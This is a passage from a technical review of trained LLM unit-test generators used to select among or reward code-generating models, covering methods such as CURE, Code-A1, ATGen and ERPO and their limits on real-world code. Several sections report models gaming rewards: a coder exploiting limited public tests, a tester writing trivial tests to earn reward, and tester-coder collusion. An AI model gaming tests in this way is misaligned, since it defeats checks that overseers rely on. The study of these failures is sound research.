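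Two other methods, ATGen and Code-A1, add little evidence on this question. ATGen's Qwen-based testers caught bugs in programs from GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o-mini had also supplied the bugs used to train them. In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues tested different pairings of trained and untrained models, but all the models came from one Qwen2.5-Coder checkpoint.

Only one row has a co-trained tester from outside the Qwen family, a Llama model trained with UTRL. The training improved its selection among Qwen3-4B's programs about as much as among Qwen3-8B's, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on the tester and coder sharing a family. But the tester was trained against a Qwen coder, as is usual for Lee and colleagues, so the result is weaker evidence about whether it could judge programs from a family whose mistakes it had never seen.

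The most important pairing would be a co-trained tester with a much stronger coder from another family. Apart from Xu and colleagues' outside models, the closest example is UTRL's Qwen3-4B tester with GPT-4o, whose single-program score is uncertain. Which of these two models is stronger depends on the settings. Qwen3-4B codes much better than GPT-4o on CURE's benchmarks when it uses long reasoning, but the Qwen coders in Lee and colleagues' experiments probably answered without long reasoning.

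I found no trial of a co-trained tester on a leading 2026 model. GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest GPT coder in CURE's experiments, dates from April 2025. Results on models like that can't show how many bugs a small tester would catch in programs from a current leading model.

Newer training methods could make it harder to reuse a tester with a stronger coder. *ZeroCoder* (2026) trains a coder and a tester without ground truth. A selection rule, such as pass counting, picks the programs and tests that appear correct, and the rewards depend on that choice. If the coder in training usually gets a type of problem wrong, the rule may pick wrong programs, and the tester could learn the same mistake. A stronger coder that solves those problems would then get lower rewards for its correct programs.

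### Weak judges and strong models on other tasks

Research outside programming covers many more combinations of strong and weak models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used fifteen models both to answer questions and to judge each other's answers. The questions included 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Each judge reasoned about an answer before declaring it correct or incorrect.

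Stronger models' mistakes were much harder for the judges to catch. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems where every model gave at least one wrong answer. They found the same trend in all three subjects and for nearly every judge. The judges usually accepted correct answers, whichever model wrote them.

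A measure from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, shows how much this matters. Suppose you keep sampling answers until the judge accepts one. With enough attempts, your accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is the judge's precision. Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as

gain = precision − accuracy without the judge

Suppose a model is right half the time and the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers. If the judge rejects 68% of the wrong ones, precision is 75%, a gain of 25 points. If it rejects only 17%, precision is 53%, a gain of 3 points.

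Using a stronger judge didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as judges of maths answers. The gap between their gains narrowed as the answering models got stronger, but mainly because neither judge helped much. On hard maths problems, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%, even for judges that were much better at solving problems.

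Some of this probably applies to unit tests. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. In code, the equivalents may be a program that crashes on most inputs and one that fails only on a rare case. Almost any correct test catches the first, but a test needs a well-chosen input to catch the second.

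But unit tests avoid one of the judges' weaknesses. A black-box tester never sees the program, so a convincing but wrong solution can't influence its tests. White-box testers such as TCS and CodeRM-8B, which see the program, lose some of this protection, although running the test still determines whether the program passes.

### Does it help to use a different family?

Lu and colleagues looked at model family more directly. They tested 37 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks in maths, logic, science and general knowledge, none of which involved programming. The judges again read answers instead of writing tests.

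Judges helped most with answers from other families, less with answers from their own family, and least with their own answers. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose written solutions were similar to their own, both within and across families.

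One reason may be that some models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model adds little. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers but only 1% to 2% of Qwen2.5's and Llama3's. CURE's results fit this explanation. Its Qwen3-4B model gained only 5.9 points by choosing among its own programs, but GPT-4o-mini gained 9.5 points from that model's tests.

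Differences in strength could explain part of both results, though. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were among the best problem solvers in Lu and colleagues' study, so the models they judged from other families were often weaker. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that weaker models' mistakes are easier to catch, whatever their family. GPT-4o-mini is also a weaker programmer than CURE's tester and has more room to improve.

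Zhou and colleagues' most striking comparison has the reverse problem. Qwen3-32B is stronger than Llama-3.1-8B but also more closely related to the Qwen2.5-72B judge, so family may account for some of the drop from 68% to 17%. To separate the effects of strength and family for unit tests, researchers would need to run one tester on programs from equally strong coders in different families, and on programs from weaker and stronger coders within one family.

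## Can a reused tester's verdicts train a different model?

Three groups have used a trained tester's tests to reward a coder during training, not just to choose among finished programs. All three report that the coder improved. But the evidence that generated tests can train a coder is stronger than the evidence that a reused tester's own verdicts can.

| Tester | Coder trained on its tests | Other sources of tests in the comparison | Did a reference solution check the tests? |
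|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, 4B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Ground truth | No check mentioned |
| Code-A1 | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | The dataset, an untrained tester, a tester with supervised training only | Not stated |
| ATGen, 7B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | The untrained model that ATGen started from, and UTGen | No check mentioned |

The last column matters because a reused tester usually works without a reference solution. If a reference solution discarded wrong tests or corrected their outputs, the tester supplied only the inputs, and the verdicts came from that solution.

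### CURE's run without ground-truth tests

Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on tests from CURE's 4B tester and another on ground-truth tests, each for 150 steps. They describe the gains in single-program accuracy, test accuracy and best-of-16 accuracy as comparable, but show them only in a chart, with no numbers in the text. For scale, CURE's full 350 steps with ground-truth tests raised this model's average single-program accuracy from 35.8% to 42.1%.

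Wang and colleagues call the run label-free because the coder's reward used no ground-truth tests, although training the tester had required them. They don't say which problems the run used, and the only training set they describe is the 4,500 CodeContests problems the tester had trained on. If the run reused those problems, the tester may have been more reliable than it would be on new ones. Still, it does fairly well on 200 CodeContests problems held out from training, where 72.2% of its tests state the right output, compared with 43.6% for the untrained Qwen3-4B.

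The comparison doesn't include a run with the untrained Qwen3-4B as the tester, so it can't show whether CURE's training made the tests a better reward. Tests that are right 44% of the time might have done nearly as well, because a wrong test that every program fails doesn't change the differences between the programs' scores.

This tolerance for wrong tests depends on how the reward is calculated from test results. CURE counts the tests a program passes, but under an all-or-nothing reward, a single wrong test would fail every correct program. If 72.2% of tests are right and their errors are independent, a correct program would pass all sixteen tests only about 0.5% of the time.

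The same difficulty may have come up in CURE's own run. Wang and colleagues found elsewhere that training a model only to code doesn't improve its tests. The 14B model's test accuracy also rose in this run, so they probably trained it as both coder and tester, with generated tests replacing ground-truth tests in both rewards. CURE's usual reward for the tester role depends on knowing which programs are correct, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to tests that are often wrong.

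No reference solution is mentioned, and CURE's training is designed to work without one. Of the three experiments, this is probably the best evidence that a tester's own verdicts can train another model. But the tester is a better programmer than the model being trained, so the result may not hold for a coder stronger than its tester.

### Training on Code-A1's saved tests

Code-A1 saved tests from several testers and used each set to train a 1.5B coder. The table combines these results with those from Code-A1's main training, in which the tester keeps learning alongside the coder.

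| Source of the tests | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (coder before training) | 63.42 | 60.87 | 29.34 | 51.21 |
| Untrained tester, saved | 69.68 | 63.66 | 32.85 | 55.40 |
| Tester with supervised training only, saved | 71.49 | 64.24 | 32.93 | 56.22 |
| Tests from the dataset | 71.15 | 63.30 | 34.23 | 56.23 |
| Code-A1's tester, saved | 71.67 | 64.42 | 34.17 | 56.75 |
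| Code-A1's tester, updated throughout | 72.69 | 63.33 | 34.82 | 56.95 |
| Code-A1's tester, updated, without the Mistake Book | 69.66 | 63.94 | 33.73 | 55.78 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that tests from Code-A1's tester are good enough to replace expensive manual annotation. The coder trained on them scored 0.52 points higher than the one trained on the dataset's tests, which means it solved about one more problem on HumanEval+, four more on MBPP+ and one fewer on BigCodeBench. The difference is small and the training runs weren't repeated, so the two sources look equally good. It's also unclear how much manual annotation the dataset, KodCode, contains, since it is described as synthetic and models may have written many of its tests.

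The untrained tester's tests raised the coder's average by 4.19 points, about three-quarters of the 5.54-point gain from the trained tester's tests. Adversarial training can account for at most the remaining 1.35 points. Supervised training alone added 0.82 of those points, and Code-A1's tester also had supervised training before its reinforcement learning.

These testers had evidently already been trained on the experiment's problems, an advantage that a reused tester wouldn't normally have. The scores for the dataset's tests are identical to those in Code-A1's main comparison, so the experiment evidently used the same 9,688 problems. The supervised tester had learned to reproduce those problems' own tests, which may explain why its average is only 0.01 points lower. Code-A1's tester had trained on the problems with a reference solution checking its outputs. The coder wasn't entirely new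 to that tester either, since it started from the same checkpoint as the coder the tester was trained with.

Whether the reference solution also corrected the saved tests matters a great deal, because the 1.5B testers are poor at stating outputs. On a benchmark of real-world functions, about 16% of the untrained tester's tests were correct, 15% of the supervised tester's and 27% of the co-trained tester's. During co-training, Code-A1 replaces wrong outputs with right ones, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether they did so for the saved tests.

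If the reference solution corrected the saved tests, the experiment shows that the trained tester chose slightly more useful inputs. That would be consistent with Code-A1's separate experiment, in which the coder did almost as well when the tester wrote only inputs. If nothing corrected the tests, the experiment shows, more surprisingly, that a coder can learn from tests that are mostly wrong, at least when the wrong ones rarely favour wrong programs. The supervised tester's tests were slightly less accurate than the untrained tester's but produced a better coder. This fits better with the tests having been corrected, though the gap of 0.82 points could also be chance.

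### ATGen's reward curves

Li and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with rewards from a different 7B tester: ATGen, UTGen or the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When each copy wrote one program per problem, the one trained with ATGen's rewards solved more APPS and Codeforces problems than the other two. Because ATGen was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the experiment compares a tester before and after training, a comparison missing from CURE's run. The result suggests that training a tester can make it a better source of reward.

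Li and colleagues also claim the result confirms that generated tests can replace human-written ones during training. Their experiment can't support this, because no coder trained on human-written tests. They don't say which problems the coders trained on, so the tester may have trained on them too.

The training curves plot the reward each coder received, not how many problems it could solve, so the even larger advantage they appear to show for ATGen may not reflect better coding. One curve averages a format score, a score for using the right tags, and the share of generated tests the program passes, while the other shows only the share of tests passed. Both depend on tests from each coder's own tester.

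This makes the curves hard to compare, because a correct program fails wrong tests. In ATGen's main evaluation, 26.6% of the untrained tester's tests had the right output, compared with 31.8% of UTGen's and 74.4% of ATGen's. If the accuracies were similar here, a perfect coder would pass about 27%, 32% and 74% of the tests, so ATGen's curve would be the highest even if the three coders were equally good.

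With the untrained tester, the average reward levelled off at about 0.7. Li and colleagues explain that the coder quickly reached full marks for format and tags, so it must have been passing about 10% of the tests. Even a perfect coder could have raised the average only to about 0.76. Li and colleagues see the plateau as a sign that the tests gave the coder too little to learn from. That may be true, but inaccurate tests would produce a low plateau anyway.

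The opposite can also happen. In one version of Code-A1, Wang and colleagues rewarded the tester only for valid tests. The tester wrote trivial tests, and the coder's reward rose although the coder learned little from them. A rising reward can therefore mean a better coder, more accurate tests or easier tests. If the pass rate exceeds the tester's accuracy, the coder must be passing some wrong tests.

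### Why good selection doesn't guarantee good training

Best-of-N selection can only choose programs the coder already writes, and it can make any one of them at most N times as likely. Training has no such limit. The usual measure of how much either method changes the coder's output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the method makes the programs it produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

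For best-of-16, suppose that no two programs tie and that a given program scores higher than a share u of the coder's programs. It wins if it beats all fifteen other candidates, which happens with probability u¹⁵. Any of the sixteen positions can hold the winner, so selection makes this program 16u¹⁵ times as likely as before. A program at the very top becomes sixteen times as likely, while one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging ln(16u¹⁵) over the selected programs gives

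KL = ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84 nats

For best-of-N, the distance is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.84 nats for 16 candidates. Ties make it smaller, and pass counts produce many ties. The maximum grows slowly with N, reaching only about 2.5 nats for 32 candidates.

Suppose that one program in a hundred contains a mistake that the tester shares, so that it passes more tests than a correct program does. Best-of-16 has such a program among its candidates about 15% of the time, so it selects one at most that often. In training, programs with the mistake receive a high reward, and each update makes the mistake more common. If each update raises its odds by 5%, it will appear in about 94% of programs after 150 updates. If the coder ended up making the mistake every time, its KL divergence from the original coder would be at least ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

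The growth rate is invented, and a mistake peculiar to one problem couldn't spread this way in practice, because Code-A1's training goes through the dataset only about three times in 111 steps. A habit that earns high rewards on many problems is a more serious danger. Code-A1's coder writes about 227,000 programs during training, so even a habit that initially appears in one program in 10,000 would have over 20 chances to be rewarded.

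Slow programs are a plausible example, since they are often easier to get right than efficient ones and tests with small inputs don't expose them. Selection may sometimes pick a slow program, but training could teach the coder to write slow programs in general, which would time out on the ground-truth tests.

Weak tests can also stop a coder from improving. Wang and colleagues describe a problem in which a program must list every distinct set of three numbers that add up to a target. Their coder's program passed both the dataset's tests and the untrained tester's tests, but it could list the same set twice. After training, the tester wrote the input −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of 0, which exposes the bug because the program lists −2, 1, 1 more than once. A coder trained on the earlier tests gets full reward for the faulty program, so the reward does not favor fixing the bug.

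CURE and Code-A1 include a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. None of the three groups reports how far its coder moved, and the training runs in CURE and Code-A1 were short. Their success therefore doesn't show that the same rewards would remain safe in a run many times longer.

### What happens when the reward is often wrong

*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about noisy rewards for code, though it used no separate tester. For each LiveCodeBench problem, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B wrote ten inputs without outputs, and the researchers added the examples from the problem statement. The model then wrote sixteen programs. The most common output on each input counted as correct, and a program's score was the share of inputs on which it gave that output.

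This score can be useful for ranking programs. For Qwen3-4B, its AUC was 0.79, meaning a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time (counting a tie as half). But 44% of the programs with perfect scores were wrong, because a mistake that most of the programs share also earns a perfect score.

Xu and colleagues then trained on the problem statements for up to 150 steps. In this table, "best possible of 16" is the share of problems that at least one of sixteen programs solved. The last two columns average results on CodeContests, CodeForces and TACO, which they did not use in training.

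| Training of Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench, single program | LiveCodeBench, best possible of 16 | Other benchmarks, single program | Other benchmarks, best possible of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 34.4 | 13.8 | 25.7 |
| GRPO on the agreement score | 27.8 | 30.9 | 13.3 | 22.1 |
| GRPO on public tests with known outputs | 33.8 | 35.4 | 14.3 | 26.3 |
| ERPO on the agreement score | 36.7 | 46.3 | 25.4 | 39.3 |

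Ordinary GRPO on the agreement score raised accuracy by only 1.8 points on the training problems and slightly lowered it elsewhere. It also made the coder's programs less varied. In a larger test on LiveCodeBench, the trained coder produced at least one correct program for 31.9% of problems with 256 attempts at each, while the untrained coder reached 32.9% with eight. Training on a noisy verdict can therefore make it less likely that a selector has a correct program to choose.

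A ranking can be good overall and still guide training poorly. If the AUC covers programs from all problems together, part of it may come from easy problems, where most programs are correct and agree with each other. But GRPO only compares programs written for the same problem. On about two-thirds of the problems, none of Qwen3-4B's sixteen programs was correct, so any program that GRPO reinforced there was wrong. Training on a reused tester's pass counts would also reinforce wrong programs on such problems whenever those programs earn different scores.

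Tests with known outputs did much better on LiveCodeBench, even though there were few of them, but they added only 0.5 points on the other benchmarks. Xu and colleagues suspect that the coder had learned to exploit the limited tests, since a program can pass all the public tests and still be wrong.

ERPO, the method Xu and colleagues propose, uses the same noisy score more cautiously. In each group of sixteen programs, it ignores the top half and makes the low-scoring programs in the bottom half less likely. It also limits how random the coder's output can become. A version that only penalized low scorers, without this limit, increased variety but hardly improved single-program accuracy, and its training eventually collapsed.

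Xu and colleagues reason that low scores are more trustworthy than high ones, because 92% of Qwen3-4B's programs with scores of 0.5 or less were wrong. But much of this contrast arises because Qwen3-4B was a weak coder, and about 74% of all its programs were wrong. Low and perfect scores were about equally informative, since a low score multiplied the odds that a program was wrong by about 4 and a perfect score divided them by about 3.6.

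This matters when the tester is reused with a stronger coder. If 80% of a coder's programs were correct and the score changed the odds by the same factors, about half of the low-scoring programs would be correct, and only about one in fifteen of the perfect-scoring ones would be wrong. Penalizing low-scoring programs would then often penalize correct ones. ERPO's results show that how a noisy score is used can matter more than how noisy it is, but the same method may not suit every coder.

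The agreement score is also more likely to reward the coder's mistakes than a typical reused tester would be. It treats the coder's own majority answer as correct, so any mistake common enough to form a majority earns a reward. A tester from another model would share only some of those mistakes. CURE's run doesn't seem to have had the same loss of variety, since its best-of-16 accuracy rose along with its single-program accuracy. However, the 14B model's tests also improved, which alone would have raised best-of-16 accuracy.

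Selection with noisy scores can also get worse with more candidates, as it did for CodeRM-8B in one setting, but the damage is usually smaller. Xu and colleagues also tried selecting among the untrained Qwen3-4B's programs, and extra candidates hardly helped. With CodeT's rule and tests from the same model, accuracy was 28.6% with four candidates, 28.0% with eight or sixteen, and 29.1% with thirty-two. With a scalar reward model, it fell from 29.7% with four to 27.4% with thirty-two. These percentages would fit a set of 175 problems, in which case the scalar model's drop is only four problems.

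### Freezing the tester or updating it

A coder's mistakes change as it learns, and a frozen tester can't adapt to them, so TCS keeps training its tester. Xu and colleagues compare TCS with a model that learned coding and testing from a fixed set of examples. That set included tests written to expose particular wrong programs, so the model mainly lacked practice on its own changing mistakes.

The benefit of that practice is uncertain. On TACO, the 7B TCS model's accuracy rose by 11.3 points when its own tests were used to select among its programs, and the fixed-data model's rose by 8.4. On LiveCodeBench, the gains were 11.8 and 12.5 points. The 1.5B models showed the same pattern. These results are only indirect evidence about updating a tester, because each model judged its own programs and the two also differed in how they were trained.

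In a closer comparison, Code-A1's coder averaged 56.95% when the tester was updated throughout training and 56.75% when the coder was trained on the tester's saved tests. Updating the tester led to higher scores on HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench but a lower score on MBPP+, so neither approach was clearly better. The coder trained with the updated tester was also trained on the Mistake Book, a store of tests that earlier programs had failed.

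Without the Mistake Book, updating the tester gave 55.78%, about a point less than using the saved tests. Wang and colleagues think the coder adapted to the newest tests and reintroduced bugs it had already fixed. A saved set avoids this because the same tests return on every pass through the data. Someone who updates a tester may therefore need to keep some old tests.

UTRL's coder roughly doubled its accuracy on TACO while its tester stayed fixed for 330 steps. UTRL used the reference solution to remove wrong tests throughout, so this result shows only that a fixed tester can support a fairly long run if something else guarantees that the tests' expected outputs are correct.

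Freezing the tester also has practical advantages. A frozen tester earns no reward, so training doesn't reward the self-collusion described earlier. A frozen black-box tester can also write all its tests once, before training starts. At CURE's average of 3,899 tokens per test on CodeContests, sixteen tests for each of 4,500 problems would take about 280 million tokens. Every later pass could reuse the same tests, and anyone with reference solutions could correct them all in advance.

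A compromise is to freeze the tester's weights but generate new tests on each pass. This makes it harder for the coder to benefit from a single wrong test or gap in coverage, but it doesn't help if the tester makes the same mistake every time. None of the three experiments compares fresh tests from a frozen tester with a saved set.

Updating the tester to fix such a mistake requires a way to recognize the mistake. A reference solution can provide this, but it can also provide correct outputs for the coder's reward directly, so the tester would only have to choose inputs. Recognizing mistakes is harder on a new set of problems with no trusted solutions or tests. Wang and colleagues suggest extending CURE to such problems by letting the model supervise itself without labels.

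As with *ZeroCoder*, the tester could then learn the coder's most common mistakes. *CoVerRL* describes a similar danger in training for reasoning problems, where the model's most common answer serves as the label. As training makes the answers more alike, the model becomes confident in systematic errors that comparing answers can no longer reveal. *CoVerRL* therefore also trains the model to verify answers, and this verifier filters errors out of the labels as it improves. The method outperformed other label-free training on Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that updating a verifier without ground truth can work. However, programs are harder to compare than reasoning answers, which are single values, because two programs can agree on every generated input and still differ on an untested one.

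## Does a tester still work on other kinds of programming task?

Researchers trained most of these testers on contest problems and evaluated them mainly on more contest problems. The few results from ordinary code are much weaker. CURE's 14B tester gives the right output in 83% of its tests on CURE's own benchmarks, but in only 32% on a benchmark of real-world functions. The five testers' own experiments provide no evidence about software projects that span many files.

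### How far the evaluations go beyond training

CURE, UTRL, ATGen and TCS were trained on contest problems, and Code-A1 was trained on single Python functions. UTRL, ATGen and TCS were evaluated only on contest problems. CURE was also evaluated on the short exercises in MBPP, and Code-A1 was also evaluated on problems that use software libraries and functions from real projects.

The contest problems are a selected group. For TCS, Xu and colleagues removed 1,600 of 7,918 candidate problems because no submitted solution passed every test. They wanted to exclude problems whose solutions can't be checked against fixed outputs, such as those where the program and the judge exchange several messages. The rule probably also excluded many problems with several valid answers, because a correct submission would have to print the expected answer on all of 50 or more tests.

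The testers still work on new and harder contest problems. The LiveCodeBench problems in TCS's evaluation date from August 2024 or later, after the training problems. On the hardest of TACO's five levels, selecting solutions with TCS-7B's tests raised accuracy from 6.7% to 12.8%.

### What CURE's accuracy figures cover

This table shows the percentage of tests with the right output before and after CURE's training.

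| Tester | LiveBench | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 26.5 | 35.8 | 28.6 | 26.7 | 18.9 |
| CURE, 7B | 54.8 | 79.4 | 57.7 | 62.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, untrained | 27.8 | 72.8 | 35.7 | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| CURE, 14B | 73.3 | 91.6 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 82.3 |

Both testers improved by at least 18 points on every benchmark. Learning the answer format can explain only a small part of the improvement, since the untrained 7B model made formatting errors in 9% of its tests and the untrained 14B model in 1%. But three choices by Wang and colleagues affect how general these results are.

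The testers trained only on CodeContests problems with a difficulty level of 2 or below, and the 200 evaluation problems come from the same pool, so the CodeContests column shows how they do on new problems of a familiar kind and difficulty. CodeForces is a better test of generality because its problems are harder and don't overlap with CodeContests. The 14B tester's accuracy is only 3.7 points lower there, while the 7B tester's is 17 points lower. However, the tester can choose tiny inputs, and these figures don't measure how many bugs such inputs catch.

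The second choice was to convert problems that ask for a function into problems that ask for a program that reads and prints text. Wang and colleagues did this for MBPP and some problems in LiveBench and LiveCodeBench. For example, if the call `work("a", [1, 2, 3])` should return 2, the converted test has "a" on one line of input, "1 2 3" on the next, and "2" as its output.

The conversion makes MBPP look much more like the training problems, so a high score there doesn't show that the tester can write tests for functions. The tester never has to write a function call, distinguish the number 5 from the string "5", or check that a function raises an error. The conversion can also lose information. For example, the lists `["a b"]` and `["a", "b"]` both become the line "a b".

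Finally, checking whether a generated test is right requires a reference solution. CodeContests and MBPP come with them. For the other three benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used programs from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model in the Qwen family, which had up to three attempts to pass all the ground-truth tests. If it failed every time, the problem had no reference solution, so the accuracy figures may leave out some of the hardest problems.

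If one of these programs had a bug that the ground-truth tests missed, the evaluation would reject correct generated tests that exposed the bug and accept incorrect ones that made the same mistake. CURE's testers are also Qwen models, which may make shared mistakes more likely. These scoring errors are unlikely to explain gains of 27 to 62 points on these three benchmarks, but they make the exact accuracy less certain.

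### Tests for real-world functions

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced UnLeakedTestBench, a benchmark of 3,909 Python functions from open-source code, in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*. They chose functions with many branches (points where the code can take different paths) and excluded any for which they found public tests. They also excluded functions that depend on other custom code in the same project, so even this benchmark leaves out much of what makes real software hard to test.

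The model is given a function's source code and generates one test at a time, each different from the last. A test is correct if the function passes it. The tester has to infer what the correct code does, without a problem statement, whereas judging a new coder's programs requires it to infer what a program should do.

The benchmark also defines its main metric, pass@k, in an unusual way, as the average share of the first k tests that are correct. Pass@k usually means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model writes five tests and only the first is right, its pass@5 is 20% on this benchmark but would be 100% under the usual definition. Pass@1 is the accuracy of the first test.

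*Code-A1* evaluated its testers on a tenth of the benchmark. Training raised the 7B tester's accuracy (pass@1) from 27.7% to 36.8%, while supervised training alone reached 29.3%. The full gain of about nine points is roughly 35 functions. Bug detection improved less. Five tests caught 51.3% of deliberately altered programs before training and 53.1% after.

It would be a mistake to compare 36.8% with Huang and colleagues' own results. On the full benchmark, the best of their twelve models reached only 17.8%, but the untrained model behind Code-A1's 7B tester scored 12.5% there and 27.7% in Code-A1's evaluation. The subset, the prompt or the sampling settings must account for the difference. (Huang and colleagues' abstract gives an average accuracy of 41.3%, but their table of results gives 12.7%.)

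Wang and colleagues also ran CURE's testers on their subset, which gives the most direct evidence of how well a contest-trained tester works on other kinds of code. The table below compares those results with the average test accuracy on CURE's five benchmarks.

| Tester | Trained to write tests on | Average on CURE's benchmarks | Pass@5 on the UnLeakedTestBench subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, untrained | None | 20.3 | 28.7 |
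| CURE, 7B | Contest problems | 60.0 | 23.7 |
| CURE, 14B | Contest problems | 82.9 | 32.2 |
| CURE, 4B | Contest problems | 78.5 | 36.9 |
| Code-A1, 7B | Single functions | Not reported | 37.2 |

CURE's 7B tester is three times as accurate as the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on CURE's contest-problem benchmarks, but less accurate on real-world functions. A large advantage on contest problems is therefore weak evidence of how two testers will compare on other code.

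The reversal could have happened even if CURE's training carried over. CURE's 7B tester started from a general model, while Qwen2.5-Coder specializes in code, which should help when the task is to read a function. The answer format was also new to CURE's testers. Wang and colleagues don't report results for the models CURE started from, so we can't tell whether CURE's training helped, hurt or made no difference.

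An accuracy of 37% could still be enough for pass counting. With the missed-bug and shared-error rates that CURE's training produced on LiveBench, the margin would be about 0.18. But those rates come from contest-style problems and may be higher for functions that return only true or false.

Contest-style code also seems easier to test for reasons other than its structure. Huang and colleagues compared UnLeakedTestBench with TestEval, which uses programs from LeetCode. Among programs with similar numbers of branches, five tests from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct covered about 90% of the branches in TestEval but about 43% in UnLeakedTestBench.

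Memorization may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues built a larger benchmark by adding functions whose tests are public, and average pass@1 rose from 12.7% to 48.4%, which implies about 58% on the added functions alone. They attribute the difference to models having seen the tests in training. That is plausible, but developers may also be more likely to write tests for functions that are easy to test. If memorization matters, scores on well-known contest problems may overstate how well a tester would do on private code.

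### What exact outputs can't easily check

A tester that writes out every input and output can't produce very large tests. TCS limits each answer to 8,192 tokens and Code-A1 to 4,096, while a contest problem may allow lists of 100,000 numbers or more. *Code-A1* describes other methods that have a model write a program to generate the large inputs, then check the outputs with a trusted program. A reused tester usually has no trusted program available.

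Some slow programs fail on short inputs. Suppose a program must count the even numbers from 1 to n. If n is 1,000,000,000,000,000,000, the answer is easy to state, but a program that checks every number will run out of time. TCS rewards tests like this because it treats a timeout by the wrong program as a success.

Requiring exact outputs is also too strict for *Code-A1*'s problem about sets of three numbers with a given sum, which doesn't specify the order of the sets. The reference solution sorts the numbers first, and the tests require the resulting order. A correct program that lists the same sets in a different order fails, whether the tests come from the dataset or from the trained tester.

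The usual solution is to check properties of the output instead. For this problem, a test could check that each set has the right sum, that no set appears twice and that none is missing. Liang and colleagues also describe tests that compare several runs, which can help when a single output is hard to predict. For example, reordering a list shouldn't change its largest number. But the tester has to use such a rule only where it applies, and the five training methods reward it for exact outputs instead.

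Each of Code-A1's tests is a single line that compares a function's result with an expected value. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out tests of stateful behavior and of input and output. For example, a function that works through side effects, such as saving an order and emailing a receipt, may return nothing to compare.

Code-A1's selection results suggest how much the kind of task might matter. Using the trained tester's tests to choose among sixteen programs from an untrained 3B coder raised accuracy by 5.3 points on HumanEval+ and 7.8 on MBPP+, but by only 1.9 on BigCodeBench, whose problems use software libraries. BigCodeBench had the most room for improvement, since the coder solved only 41.8% of its problems with a single program. Some of the difference may come from problems where all sixteen programs were wrong.

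### Choosing among patches in a repository

A repository holds all the files of a software project. A coder working in one usually writes a patch, which is a set of changes meant to fix a reported issue. The tester needs information about which files matter, how the project runs its tests, and what the person who reported the issue wanted. Running the tests also takes more work. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that each issue may need its own isolated environment, whereas one Python installation can run the programs for thousands of contest problems.

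*R2E-Gym* (2025) provides evidence that generated tests can still help. It sampled 26 attempts per issue from its 32B coding model on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. A testing agent, a model that can use tools, wrote tests to rank the patches. Selection improved substantially as the number of attempts grew.

Many of the tests didn't distinguish well between correct and incorrect patches. Some were what *R2E-Gym* calls toxic, meaning that they passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. Toxic tests were rare overall, but they made up as much as 10% of the tests for a small group of issues.

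If the other tests catch most bugs, they can easily outweigh that many toxic ones in a pass count. But if most tests give both patches the same result, a few toxic ones can decide which patch scores higher.

These weaknesses also affect training. *SWE-RM* (2025) introduced a reward model that scores an agent's work without running tests. Coding agents trained with its scores solved 3 percentage points more of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified than agents trained with feedback from running code. Tests typically give only a pass or a fail, so they can't rank two attempts that both pass or both fail.

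Other benchmarks measure the tests themselves. SWT-Bench checks whether a test fails on the original code and passes after the developers' fix. In TestGenEval, models write or complete whole test files for real Python projects. A good score on either would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the tests can choose among new patches, because a test that accepts the developers' fix may reject another valid one. Suppose a program should raise an error when a settings file is missing. If the developers' fix raises one type of error and the test requires that type, the test will reject a patch that reasonably raises another.

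None of this shows how a tester trained on contest problems would perform in a repository. The *R2E-Gym* testing agent worked in repositories from the start, and the experiments with CURE, UTRL, ATGen, Code-A1 and TCS don't include patches. A survey by Liang and colleagues, covering work up to late September 2026, lists trials of frozen testers on new repositories among the research still needed.

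Predicting outputs should still be useful for parts of a project that resemble contest problems, such as a function that parses dates or calculates a price. But the testers were not trained on most of the other work of testing a patch, such as finding the relevant code and preparing its environment.

### Other programming languages

Tests that consist of text input and output can run on programs in any language. CURE's tests could therefore check a C++ program unchanged, but Code-A1's are lines of Python and would need translation.

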